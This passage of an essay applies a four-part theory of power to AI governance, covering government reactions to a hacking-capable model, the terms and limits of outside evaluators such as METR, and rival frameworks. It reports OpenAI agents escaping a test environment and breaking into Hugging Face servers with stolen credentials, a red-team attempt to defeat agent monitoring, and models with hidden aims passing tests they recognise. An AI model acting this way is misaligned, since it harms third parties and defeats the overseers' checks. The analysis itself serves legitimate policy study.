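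Standard error = √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ *n* + 0.58 × 0.42 ÷ *n*), where *n* is the number of people who see each version

The standard error is about 1 point with 5,000 people per version, so the experiment can detect the difference. With 50 officials per version, it is about 10 points, and the experiment would miss any effect much smaller than 20 points. Finding no effect among a hundred officials is therefore very weak evidence that there is none.

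In a field experiment published in 2023, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Stories engaged the legislators at least as well as expert information did. But the experiment measured attention, such as whether a legislator followed a link, so it doesn't show whether the emails changed votes.

### The months after Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, whose hacking ability alarmed an administration that had promised to remove barriers to AI. By mid-June the president had signed an order on early government access to new models, and the Commerce Department had restricted two Anthropic models.

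The timing fits the event explanation best. The 2023 Bletchley declaration, in which the United States took part, had named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. CAISI had been responsible for cybersecurity and weapons risks since June 2025, and the Pentagon had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026. Officials had therefore used the language of security for years, but they issued the orders only after a model could do some of what they had described. People with different starting points also moved in the same direction. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had not shared the administration's enthusiasm for preemption, wrote that Mythos had persuaded her that federal safety rules were needed.

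The innovation frame persisted after the event. Trump put off signing his order in May partly for fear of losing the lead over China, and the title of the version he signed contains "innovation" and "security" but not "safety".

The security frame may have influenced how the government acted more than whether it acted. An official who thinks of AI as a security matter would find it natural that the order lets the head of the National Security Agency, not CAISI, choose which models it covers. But the agency's expertise could also explain this arrangement, since Mythos was alarming because it could hack, and the agency knows more about hacking than almost anyone. A model that was dangerous for another reason, such as skill in biology, would be a better test. If the agency still decided whether to cover that model, the frame would be the more likely explanation.

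Commerce's June order applied only to foreign nationals, although the department was worried about a way round Anthropic's safeguards that an American criminal could use as easily as a foreign one. Officials could have limited the order this way because they look for danger abroad. The limit may equally be a result of the law, because export controls were a fast tool and they work by restricting foreigners. When the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act wrote a new power, they proposed letting Commerce suspend a dangerous model altogether. The limit in June therefore probably owed more to the available law than to the way officials thought.

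The event cannot be completely separated from its description. Anthropic, which had long campaigned for safety rules, decided how to present Mythos and briefed officials on it. Another company might have released a similar model as a better tool for programmers, and the government might have taken months longer to react. To see how much the description mattered, a researcher could compare how quickly officials responded to models with similar hacking ability whose developers gave different degrees of warning.

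### When changing someone's mind is not power

Even if the words did change minds, Barnett and Duvall would not necessarily call this power, because their definition of power excludes free persuasion. They give no test for when persuasion is free, but it seems reasonable to ask whether the listener knew of other descriptions and could reject this one without a penalty.

Trahan passes both parts of this test. She had heard the case for and against federal rules, and nobody punished members of Congress who were unimpressed by Mythos. If the evidence convinced her, that was persuasion, however much Anthropic benefited. The participants who read Hoes and Gilardi's headlines were also free to disagree, but they didn't know that others were reading different ones.

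The staff of Britain's institute are in a different position, because their minister changed the institute's priorities along with its name. The new priorities applied to a researcher who wanted to study bias there, whether or not the researcher agreed with them. This is control through an employer, which is closer to compulsory power. Productive power might come later, if a graduate joins the institute in 2030 and takes it for granted, without anyone having argued for it, that AI risk means crime and hostile states.

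The experiments are the cleanest evidence that words have effects, but they mostly measure the kind of influence that Barnett and Duvall leave out. Productive power would work through years of repetition across a whole society, so it is difficult to find a control group that has not been exposed to the same vocabulary. Neither a large nor a small effect in a survey would settle whether the fourth view is right.

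Words affect policy most clearly when they are in a law, because then they can bind people who disagree with them. Hegseth labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The company's conduct was the same in both cases, but only the label under the statute with the broader definition of that risk survived in court. Hegseth's aims came first, since he chose which statutes to invoke, but wording that Congress had written years earlier helped decide the outcome.

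## Developers and outside evaluators, read through all four forms

Frontier developers let a few outside bodies test their models. METR studies what models can do without human help and whether people could lose control of them. Apollo Research looks for deception, while Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI concentrate on security risks. OpenAI has given outsiders early versions of its models since GPT-4, launched in March 2023. A developer could refuse them all access, but then nobody outside the company would have first-hand evidence about its unreleased models.

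Nobody appears to have read this relationship through Barnett and Duvall's four forms before.

### What the parties agreed

In September 2026 Amodei promised that evaluators working inside Anthropic could publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. In private, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

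Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) set out terms on October 15 under which a team from METR would get "employee-like access" and publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto the reports but can require narrow redactions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. Other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

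OpenAI announced its agreements in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a start-up that took investment from Anthropic in 2025. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Two METR publications show how such terms work in practice. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under older terms for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was based on much more access.

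| Arrangement | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 20 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto the review or redact any part |
| METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 5 | Eleven weeks inside the company, with interviews and internal data | Could redact any non-public information |
| Anthropic's terms for METR, announced October 15 | Employee-like, for six people | No veto, but narrow redactions |
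| OpenAI's terms for four assessors, announced mid-November | An agreed scope for each | Can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |

Anthropic made no redactions to the review it could have vetoed, but in the November assessment it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An evaluator that has spent weeks with internal data could reveal many more secrets than one that has read a single report. A developer can therefore give up its veto and grant much more access, yet still withhold more information.

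### Compulsory power: who can end the arrangement

A developer can grant, narrow or end an evaluator's access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. That is about 27.5 weeks of work, or roughly half a year, for one person.

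Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Federal bank examiners have more power, since an American bank cannot send them home and their agency can order the bank to change what it does. METR cannot insist on seeing anything, but it can tell the public what it found, within the limits of the redactions, whereas federal rules keep bank examination reports secret.

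A developer's power to end access can affect an evaluator even if it is never used, because an evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report may write a milder one. There is no public sign that METR has done this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, a finding few companies would want published. This is only one case, though, and outsiders could not tell if METR had softened a draft before publication.

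Government testers have a much stronger actor behind them. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which forced two Anthropic models off the market in June. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) calls the centre by a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and says a White House office recently asked for informal reports from the centre's officials. If so, a developer that shows CAISI a flaw may also be showing it to the people who can punish the company. That might make the developer fix the flaw faster, or share less next time.

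### The OpenAI dismissals

An evaluator gets much of its information from the developer's employees, over whom the developer has an employer's power. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On October 1 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

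ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave no details of what the researchers had shared.

The three researchers deny mishandling anything. Korbak was told he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the three wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies,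 dated October 8 in Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the researchers warned that messages about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

Outsiders cannot decide between these accounts without seeing what the three sent. OpenAI may have kept quiet because describing the material would disclose it, but its silence also means that remaining staff cannot tell exactly what they may share. OpenAI did not shut METR out afterwards. On October 22 METR published the results of a three-week attempt to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents, and in November it became one of the four assessors. This is evidence against OpenAI being hostile to outside evaluation as such, but OpenAI may still have wanted to control which employees talk to evaluators, and about what.

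If employees now tell METR less because they fear for their jobs, OpenAI has exercised compulsory power over them, even if it only meant to enforce a reasonable confidentiality rule. METR would also lose information while its agreement stayed the same. If OpenAI and METR kept records, a researcher could measure the effect by comparing how often staff answered evaluators' questions before and after October.

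### Institutional power: the rules on scope and publication

A developer can rewrite its own access terms, but a few rules that no single party controls have begun to appear. Anthropic signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent evaluators. METR also discloses whether a company redacted a report and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. It applied a version of this practice to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so four competitors accepted roughly the same rule from an organisation that does not regulate them.

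These rules mostly affect people who took no part in writing them. METR could publish its conclusion that Anthropic is improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Scientists elsewhere cannot narrow that range because much of the best evidence is redacted. METR adds that the redacted evidence often had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second reader would be most useful.

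A few weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, argued for the opposite approach in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers do not have to trust their judgement. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, and outsiders could tell a demanding evaluator from a lenient one. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable.

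Anthropic said its redactions removed information that could speed up other developers. This reason is both commercial and safety-related, since a company that thinks the race is too fast should not speed up its rivals. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full report, and the company declined. On December 4 he replied that its reasoning added to concerns that developers put competition ahead of public safety, and he asked for a confidential copy by December 11 (Byrne 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

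The request for a confidential copy for Parliament distinguishes the two motives better than the public argument could. Rivals would be unlikely to learn anything from that copy unless the committee leaked it, so a refusal would need another justification, such as doubts about the committee's security.

The US government, like companies, keeps some AI testing out of public view. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House cyber office declined to release key documents about the government's voluntary testing scheme. The administration had reached an agreement in September with Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The public therefore knows less about some government tests than about those run by METR, a private body.

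### Structural power: two unequal positions

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations that METR carried out, 12 of them in partnership with the model's developer. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. METR needed the developer's cooperation for every closed model on the list.

An evaluator's ability to examine unreleased models therefore comes entirely from its relation with the developer. The developer's main abilities don't depend on evaluators, since OpenAI and Google were building models before METR existed. By the test applied earlier to cloud companies and their tenants, this one-sided dependence would be structural leverage.

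The narrower positions of "assessed developer" and "embedded assessor" come closer to passing. A company cannot be independently assessed without an assessor, and being assessed gives it new capacities, such as answering a legislator who doubts its safety claims. The two positions are also very unequal in capacity. The developer decides what to build, when to release it and which evaluator to invite, while the evaluator can look, test and describe.

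Structural power may also shape what the weaker side wants. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would have to step aside. METR also has six levels of confidentiality, and its staff use codenames for unreleased models (METR, 2026). People who spend years guarding developers' secrets may come to share the developers' view of what has to stay secret.

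Security is a more ordinary explanation for the secrecy. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, but an evaluator that leaked a developer's unreleased model would do real harm. METR also said publicly that Anthropic had removed most of the best evidence, which suggests that METR's staff have not simply adopted the company's outlook.

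### Productive power: what counts as a measurable risk

Tests turn a vague worry into a number that companies and officials can act on. METR's best-known measure is the "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. OpenAI lists this measure among the outside evaluations of GPT-5. People who learn to describe AI progress in hours will notice when a model can suddenly complete a two-day programming job, but may not notice when a model makes users more dependent on it.

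Evaluators helped to write the categories they now apply. In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, described the basic parts of a "responsible scaling policy", an early form of the safety frameworks that most leading developers now publish. In November 2026 METR disagreed with Anthropic, arguing that the company's models might have crossed an early warning threshold, but both were working within a scheme they had helped to make normal. Neither controls that scheme, which fits Barnett and Duvall's account of productive power.

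The categories can also change. In January 2025 METR argued that testing models before release did not adequately manage risk, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it. By August 2026 METR staff were inside Anthropic studying how the company used its own models. The Hugging Face break-in, which involved agents under test, probably did more to persuade companies than METR's argument had.

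Some dangers are hard to measure at all. Seth and Sankarapu point out that a model with a hidden aim can behave well whenever it suspects a test, and so leave the same record as a model without one. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden aim, that ordinary models always pass a behavioural test, and that a model with a hidden aim fails it half the time (invented figures). After a pass, the chance of a hidden aim falls from 10% to

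(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 5%

If the model recognises the test and always passes, the chance stays at 10%, and the evaluator has learned nothing from the result.

Tests that read a model's internal activity may do better. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which such tests caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If a test that good worked for hidden aims, a clean result would cut the 10% to

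(0.1 × 0.05) ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.6%

That condition is very uncertain, because the researchers already knew which answers were deceptive, and nobody knows what a real hidden aim would look like inside a new model. The tests also need access to the model's weights or internal activity, which outside evaluators often lack. The terms of access therefore help determine which dangers can be measured, and an unmeasured danger is easy to leave out of a safety report.

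Cotra makes the related point that calling this work an "audit" could persuade people that settled standards exist. Auditors check claims against such standards, but there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies' claims about this risk are too imprecise to verify.

### The power that evaluators have

A defender of the present arrangements could argue that this understates evaluators' power. Evaluators have reputations that developers want to benefit from, they publish, and the law is starting to require their work.

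An evaluator's reputation matters because few organisations can do the work. Both Anthropic and OpenAI chose METR, and either would have to explain itself if METR withdrew. METR takes no payment from developers, although it uses access and computing credits they provide, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to its *Updates*. It could therefore keep operating without a developer's goodwill, but it would lose access to that developer's unreleased models. Politics can also damage an evaluator's reputation, as the attacks over ties to effective altruism show.

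Public reports have had visible effects. In May METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text along the lines of the second. The exchange evidently led Anthropic to rewrite the text, though METR also changed its review, and it is unclear how much Anthropic would have changed anyway. In September METR's president testified to the US Senate about the Hugging Face incident. Byrne probably would not have known to ask for the missing evidence if METR had not been free to disclose that it was missing.

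In each of these cases, the evaluator depended on someone else, such as a legislator or an embarrassed executive, to act on its findings. This gave it real influence, though partly through persuasion. Legal force would change this dependence more than reputation can, and the EU's code of practice and the American bills on licensed auditors are steps towards legal force.

### The reform that each reading suggests

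If the main problem is compulsory power, the remedy is a right of access that the developer cannot revoke, backed by a regulator, as in banking. The OpenAI dismissals suggest that employees also need protection when they give evaluators information within published rules. Publishing the rules in advance would also help a company that wants to punish a genuine leak.

The institutional reading suggests changes to the terms of publication. Every developer could face the same limit on delays, and someone other than the developer could decide disputed redactions. A regulator or a legislative committee could also receive the full text in confidence, as Byrne has asked. This would burden developers less than full publication, but it would help outside scientists only a little, since they still could not see the evidence.

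Adding more evaluators would do little about structural power if each still needed a developer's invitation. Changing the positions of developer and evaluator would mean having a public body assign evaluators, or allowing developers to release a model only after a completed assessment. Developers would object that a slow or mistaken evaluator could delay a good product, so this reform would need a deadline and an appeals process.

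On the productive reading, the first need is better and more varied measurement. Governments could pay for research into hidden aims, give evaluators access to models' internal activity, and let people who are not currently involved propose what to test for. None of OpenAI's four assessors specialises in jobs or discrimination, for example. This reform is hard to combine with a legal duty to pass tests, because a law written now would probably lock in today's tests, and companies would have a reason to defend them long after better ones existed.

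## Objections to the four-part division and rival schemes

Reading a single relationship, such as the one between developers and their evaluators, in four ways is useful only if the four readings differ and could turn out to be wrong. Critics doubt that either condition is met. Some would also not call the impersonal forms "power", and most people who write about power and AI have devised their own schemes.

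### Whether impersonal effects are power

Twelve years before Barnett and Duvall's article, Guzzini proposed keeping "power" for what agents, whether people or organisations, can bring about. He would use "governance" for effects that no particular agent causes, and study the two together. Under this division, compulsory and institutional power would still be power, while structural and productive power would mostly become governance.

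Guzzini thinks that stretching a single concept of power too far leads to mistakes, such as treating anyone who benefits from an arrangement as powerful. A start-up that sells testing tools gains from a law requiring tests, but it may have had no influence on the law. Another mistake is to blame individuals for an effect that comes from the routines of thousands of people.

Barnett and Duvall reply that Guzzini limits power to intended effects and so overlooks unintended harm. This misdescribes the 1993 article they cite, in which Guzzini criticises theories that leave out unintended effects. His example is the German central bank, which raised interest rates after reunification to control domestic inflation and so helped set off a speculative attack on the pound and the lira in September 1992. On his account, German decision-makers had power over Britain and Italy whether or not they meant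 to use it.

They also reply that separating power from governance creates a "false dichotomy", because governing always involves power. This is a better point, since a reader who learns that something is merely "governance" may conclude that nobody has an advantage to give up. But Guzzini does not treat power and governance as opposites, because he wants to study how impersonal rules strengthen particular agents. He also admits that the choice of words is a convention.

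Guzzini has the better case on responsibility. "OpenAI decided this" and "everyone in the field has come to assume this" need different evidence, and calling both "power" makes it easy to infer the first from the second. His own terms would work badly for AI, however, because people in AI policy use "governance" to mean deliberately written laws and company policies. A single category of governance would also combine the employment relation and the vocabulary of risk, which call for different remedies. A reasonable compromise is to keep all four forms but answer "who decided?" only with compulsory or institutional power.

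### When one case fits several forms

Barnett and Duvall wanted their categories to be mutually exclusive, but Moon (2019), in *Power in global governance*, found them hard to separate in global health. A physician's power over a patient looks structural because neither position exists without the other. It also looks institutional because the physician applies prescribing rules, and productive because it involves classifying someone as a "patient". Moon adds that truly compulsory power is rare, since people under threat can usually accept the consequences instead of obeying. Anthropic did this when it refused the Pentagon's terms.

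The best reply to the objection that the four forms overlap is that they classify how an effect comes about, and one case can involve several of them. Barnett and Duvall say that structural and productive power overlap in several respects. Eshete, Tomson and colleagues (2026), in *Power in Global Health*, call the forms distinguishable in analysis but "bundled" in practice.

That reply is convincing only if researchers can separate the elements of the bundle, for example by finding cases where one element changed and the others stayed the same.

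A researcher could separate compulsory from institutional power by looking at what happens when the person in charge changes but the rules do not. If each new director of the National Security Agency changes the list of "covered frontier models" at will, the director has compulsory power over developers. If the list hardly changes because staff follow a settled procedure, the power is closer to institutional.

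Separating institutional from structural power requires changing the rules while keeping the employment relation the same. Suppose a new law lets researchers at AI companies publish safety findings without their employer's permission. Any control the employer loses came from the old rules and was institutional. If the employer still chooses the projects and owns the results, that control comes from the employment relation and is structural.

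A label used without the paired position helps to distinguish productive from structural power. For example, a health app may tell its users that they are "pre-diabetic" with no physician involved. If they start to live as patients, the physician's position cannot explain the label's effect.

Even good data may not show how much each form contributed. Suppose that 20% of developers would let the government test their models without any rule or threat, 30% with a rule alone, 40% with a threat alone, and 80% with both. The rule adds 10 points by itself and the threat adds 20, but together they add 60. The remaining

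60 − 10 − 20 = 30 points

appear only when both are present, and any way of dividing them between the two is arbitrary. Barnett and Duvall therefore have good reason to discourage contests between the forms. In a case like this, the question of whether governments or venues "really" decide has no single answer.

### Power as an answer to everything

If every outcome reflects some form of power, attributing an outcome to power explains nothing. Guzzini warns that power arguments sound so plausible that they often end an inquiry. He also describes a circular argument in which analysts say the winner won because it had more power, then measure power by who won.

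Barnett and Duvall do not count free persuasion or joint action as power, which somewhat limits how widely the concept applies. But they think wholly voluntary cases are rare, and a researcher who agrees will find power almost everywhere. Moon removes the limit altogether by counting persuasion as power.

A partial defence of the four-part division is that a classification makes no predictions. Guzzini points out that concepts, unlike theories, do not explain things, so an observation can refute a claim that uses the four forms but not the forms themselves. The forms can still be useless if the claims people make with them are too vague to refute.

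As a remedy, Eshete and colleagues propose specifying who has power, over whom, on what matter and at what cost. The claim "Technology companies have power over AI policy" does not meet this requirement. The claim "In June 2026 the Commerce Department could stop Anthropic from serving foreign users, at the cost of cutting off American customers too" does, and evidence could disprove it.

Eshete and colleagues also counted terms in 1,144 abstracts from a search on power and global health. "Power relations" appeared in 8.0% of them and "power asymmetry" in 6.8%, but "structural power" appeared in only 0.7% and "compulsory power" in 0.1%, or about one abstract. They conclude that people in the field often name power but rarely theorise it. The count probably exaggerates the problem, since someone can study how a government forced a company to cut its prices without using the phrase "compulsory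 power".

### Refuting a claim about productive power

Moon objects that productive power has no identifiable holder. Barnett and Duvall could answer that this distinguishes it from the other forms, but then it is unclear what evidence would count against a claim that productive power exists.

Guzzini's discussion of the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu suggests a way to test whether officials take the category "frontier AI" for granted. Bourdieu used the word "doxa" for what a society treats as self-evident, which loses its influence once people have to justify it consciously. Officials would use such a category without giving reasons, but they have argued about the definition of "frontier AI" for years. Its influence now probably depends more on the laws and agreements that use it. The underlying assumption that the most capable models need their own category may still be doxa.

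Repealing a law would provide a stronger test of productive power. Suppose a state requires developers to publish safety frameworks and later drops the requirement. If companies keep writing detailed frameworks when no customer, insurer or regulator asks for them, the law has probably changed what they think a responsible developer does. If they stop within a year, they were only complying, and the claim about productive power fails. xAI met California's requirement with a short, general framework, which looks like mere compliance, but xAI is only one company and the law is still in force.

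### Shared interests and shared ideas

Rules can also come about for reasons other than power. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) surveys explanations based on power, interests and ideas. In the interest-based explanation, governments cooperate because AI's harms cross borders and countries with weaker rules might gain a competitive edge. International organisations help them share information and trust each other's promises.

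Some evidence supports this. An inventory kept by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, lists 166 AI governance initiatives launched by international organisations from 2015 to 2021 and 154 by national authorities. But the numbers do not show why governments chose international bodies, and a powerful state may prefer one it can influence. When Tallberg and colleagues wrote, nobody had systematically tested the interests explanation.

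The evidence that ideas have influence is that different countries' ethical principles for AI have become similar. If good arguments led governments to the same conclusions, they were freely persuaded and no power was involved, but power may have been involved if they copied a few prominent texts because no others were available. Comparing the documents' dates and wording would help to show which happened.

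Power can also operate where interests are shared, because an agreement that benefits everyone may still benefit some members more. Suppose two countries are choosing a common standard for reporting AI incidents, with these invented values.

| Outcome | Value to country A | Value to country B |
|---|---|---|
| No common standard | 3 | 3 |
| A's standard | 10 | 6 |
| B's standard | 6 | 10 |

Either standard is better for both countries than none, so shared interests explain why they agree, but not why they adopt A's standard, which is worth 4 more to A than B's. If A got its standard by hosting the talks and writing the draft, it exercised institutional power.

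A researcher could test whether hosting a negotiation gives a country power over the text by comparing how often hosts' drafts and similar drafts from other countries prevail across many negotiations. If hosts' drafts prevailed no more often, hosting would have given them little power. Shared interests would then be enough to explain the outcome wherever the competing drafts were about equally good for everyone.

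### Schemes written for AI

*AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, by Swati Srivastava and Justin Bullock, has the scheme closest to Barnett and Duvall's, with three types of power. Instrumental power is direct influence through resources such as money, structural power comes from an advantageous position, and discursive power shapes what people want and how they see themselves. For example, to sell its Vision Pro headset, Apple could lobby against privacy rules (instrumental), use its dominance in other devices (structural), and encourage consumers to want the product (discursive).

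The scheme is easy to apply, but its categories overlap because it derives from Lukes's faces of power, which also overlap. Its "structural power" covers agenda-setting, market dominance and a state's surveillance of its population. Srivastava and Bullock also concede that a company's influence on people's identities is harder to track than its spending.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that some AI systems have become a fourth centre of power beside people, the state and enterprises. All four can use economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical power. Epistemic power is control over data and what people accept as fact, and narrative power is control over how people interpret it. They count a system as an actor if others must arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass it. Like a corporation,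 it does not need to be conscious.

This test is too broad. One of their examples is the algorithm that the British government used to grade students after it cancelled their exams in 2020 during the pandemic. Students had to treat the grades as decisions, but the government abandoned the algorithm after a public outcry, so it was a tool that ministers controlled.

Lazar (2024) proposes a stricter test in *Automatic Authorities*. A system very likely has power over people if it can substantially affect them, could have done otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. The grading algorithm fails this test. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers come closer to passing, at least while nobody was controlling them. If they pass, Barnett and Duvall's category of compulsory power only needs to include such systems among its actors. This would not excuse OpenAI,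 because unintended effects also count as power.

Lazar already considers ChatGPT and Claude clear cases of systems that exercise power over their users. This is harder to accept because a developer can change its model or withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, though that is not the same as controlling what the model tells each of millions of people.

Lazar describes three ways to exercise power over people: affecting their interests, changing their options, and influencing their beliefs and desires. Like Guzzini, he applies the word "power" only to agents. He also considers how small effects add up. If 10 million voters are evenly divided between two parties and a chatbot persuades one in 200 of one party's supporters to switch, only 25,000 people change their vote, but the other party wins by 50,000.

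No published source gives the entries in the table below, and several are open to dispute.

| Form | Srivastava and Bullock | Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues | Lazar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compulsory** | Instrumental power | Physical power, and economic or authoritative power that one actor uses directly on another | Helping or harming people, and removing their options |
| **Institutional** | The agenda-setting part of structural power | Authoritative power that works through courts and other institutions | Only where agents control people's options through shared rules |
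| **Structural** | Little, apart from the effects of automation on capital and labour | Nothing | Outside the definition of power |
| **Productive** | Discursive power, though companies often direct it | Epistemic and narrative power, where no single actor directs it | Outside the definition, unless an agent shapes people's beliefs |
| **No clear place in the four forms** | AI agents as decision-makers | AI as a fourth actor | Persuasion with honest evidence |

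These three schemes almost entirely leave out structural power in Barnett and Duvall's sense. They begin with actors and then consider what each can do, so they mostly overlook the relations that make the actors what they are. An analyst who used only these schemes could easily miss the difference between giving AI researchers a wider choice of employers and changing what an employer may decide.

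The most important disagreement for AI is about persuasion. Barnett and Duvall would not say the chatbot had power over the 25,000 voters if it gave them good reasons that they were free to reject. Lazar would, and he would also consider how few people decided what the chatbot argued. His view seems better suited to a system that talks to millions, because concentrated influence matters even if each conversation is fair.

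Lazar also distinguishes three standards for judging power: whether people use it for good ends, in the right way, and with proper authority. Barnett and Duvall's forms describe how power works, not whether it is legitimate. Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" concerned authority, so the four forms can describe his dispute with Anthropic but not show who was right.

### How global health repaired the same scheme

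Moon built directly on Barnett and Duvall and replaced the four forms with eight types, distinguished by the source of an actor's influence: physical, economic, structural, institutional, moral, expert, discursive and network power. Moon argued that hundreds or thousands of organisations interact in global health, and that even those usually considered weak can have large effects. *Understanding the role of power and its relationship to the implementation*, a study of polio eradication in India, used the eight types to analyse how people dealt with obstacles to the campaign.

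The longer list is convenient for fieldwork because researchers can look for money, expertise or contacts more easily than for "constitution", but it does not remove the overlap. In the comparison that accompanies *Power in global governance*, structural, moral and discursive power each correspond to two of Barnett and Duvall's forms, and network power corresponds to none. The list makes part of productive power easier to test by assigning it to holders such as experts, but it leaves little room for categories that nobody controls.

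Sorting power by its source can also lead to what Eshete and colleagues, following Baldwin, call the "power-as-resource fallacy", which confuses what actors have with what they can make others do. Guzzini repeats Baldwin's example of a robber who threatens to shoot someone already planning suicide. The robber has a real gun but little power over that person. An export order would be similarly weak against a developer with no foreign customers or staff.

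Eshete and colleagues keep the four forms but also require writers to name the parties, the matter and the cost. This is probably the better repair for AI, since writers must then say what a government or a company could achieve. One flaw is that they define power as an actor's capacity while also accepting productive power, which may belong to no actor.

Expert power would be the most useful of Moon's additions for AI. It describes the influence of evaluators and scientists whose findings change a policy without a threat or a vote. Much of this influence is persuasion, but a study that left it out would miss one of the few ways people without money or office affect what developers do.
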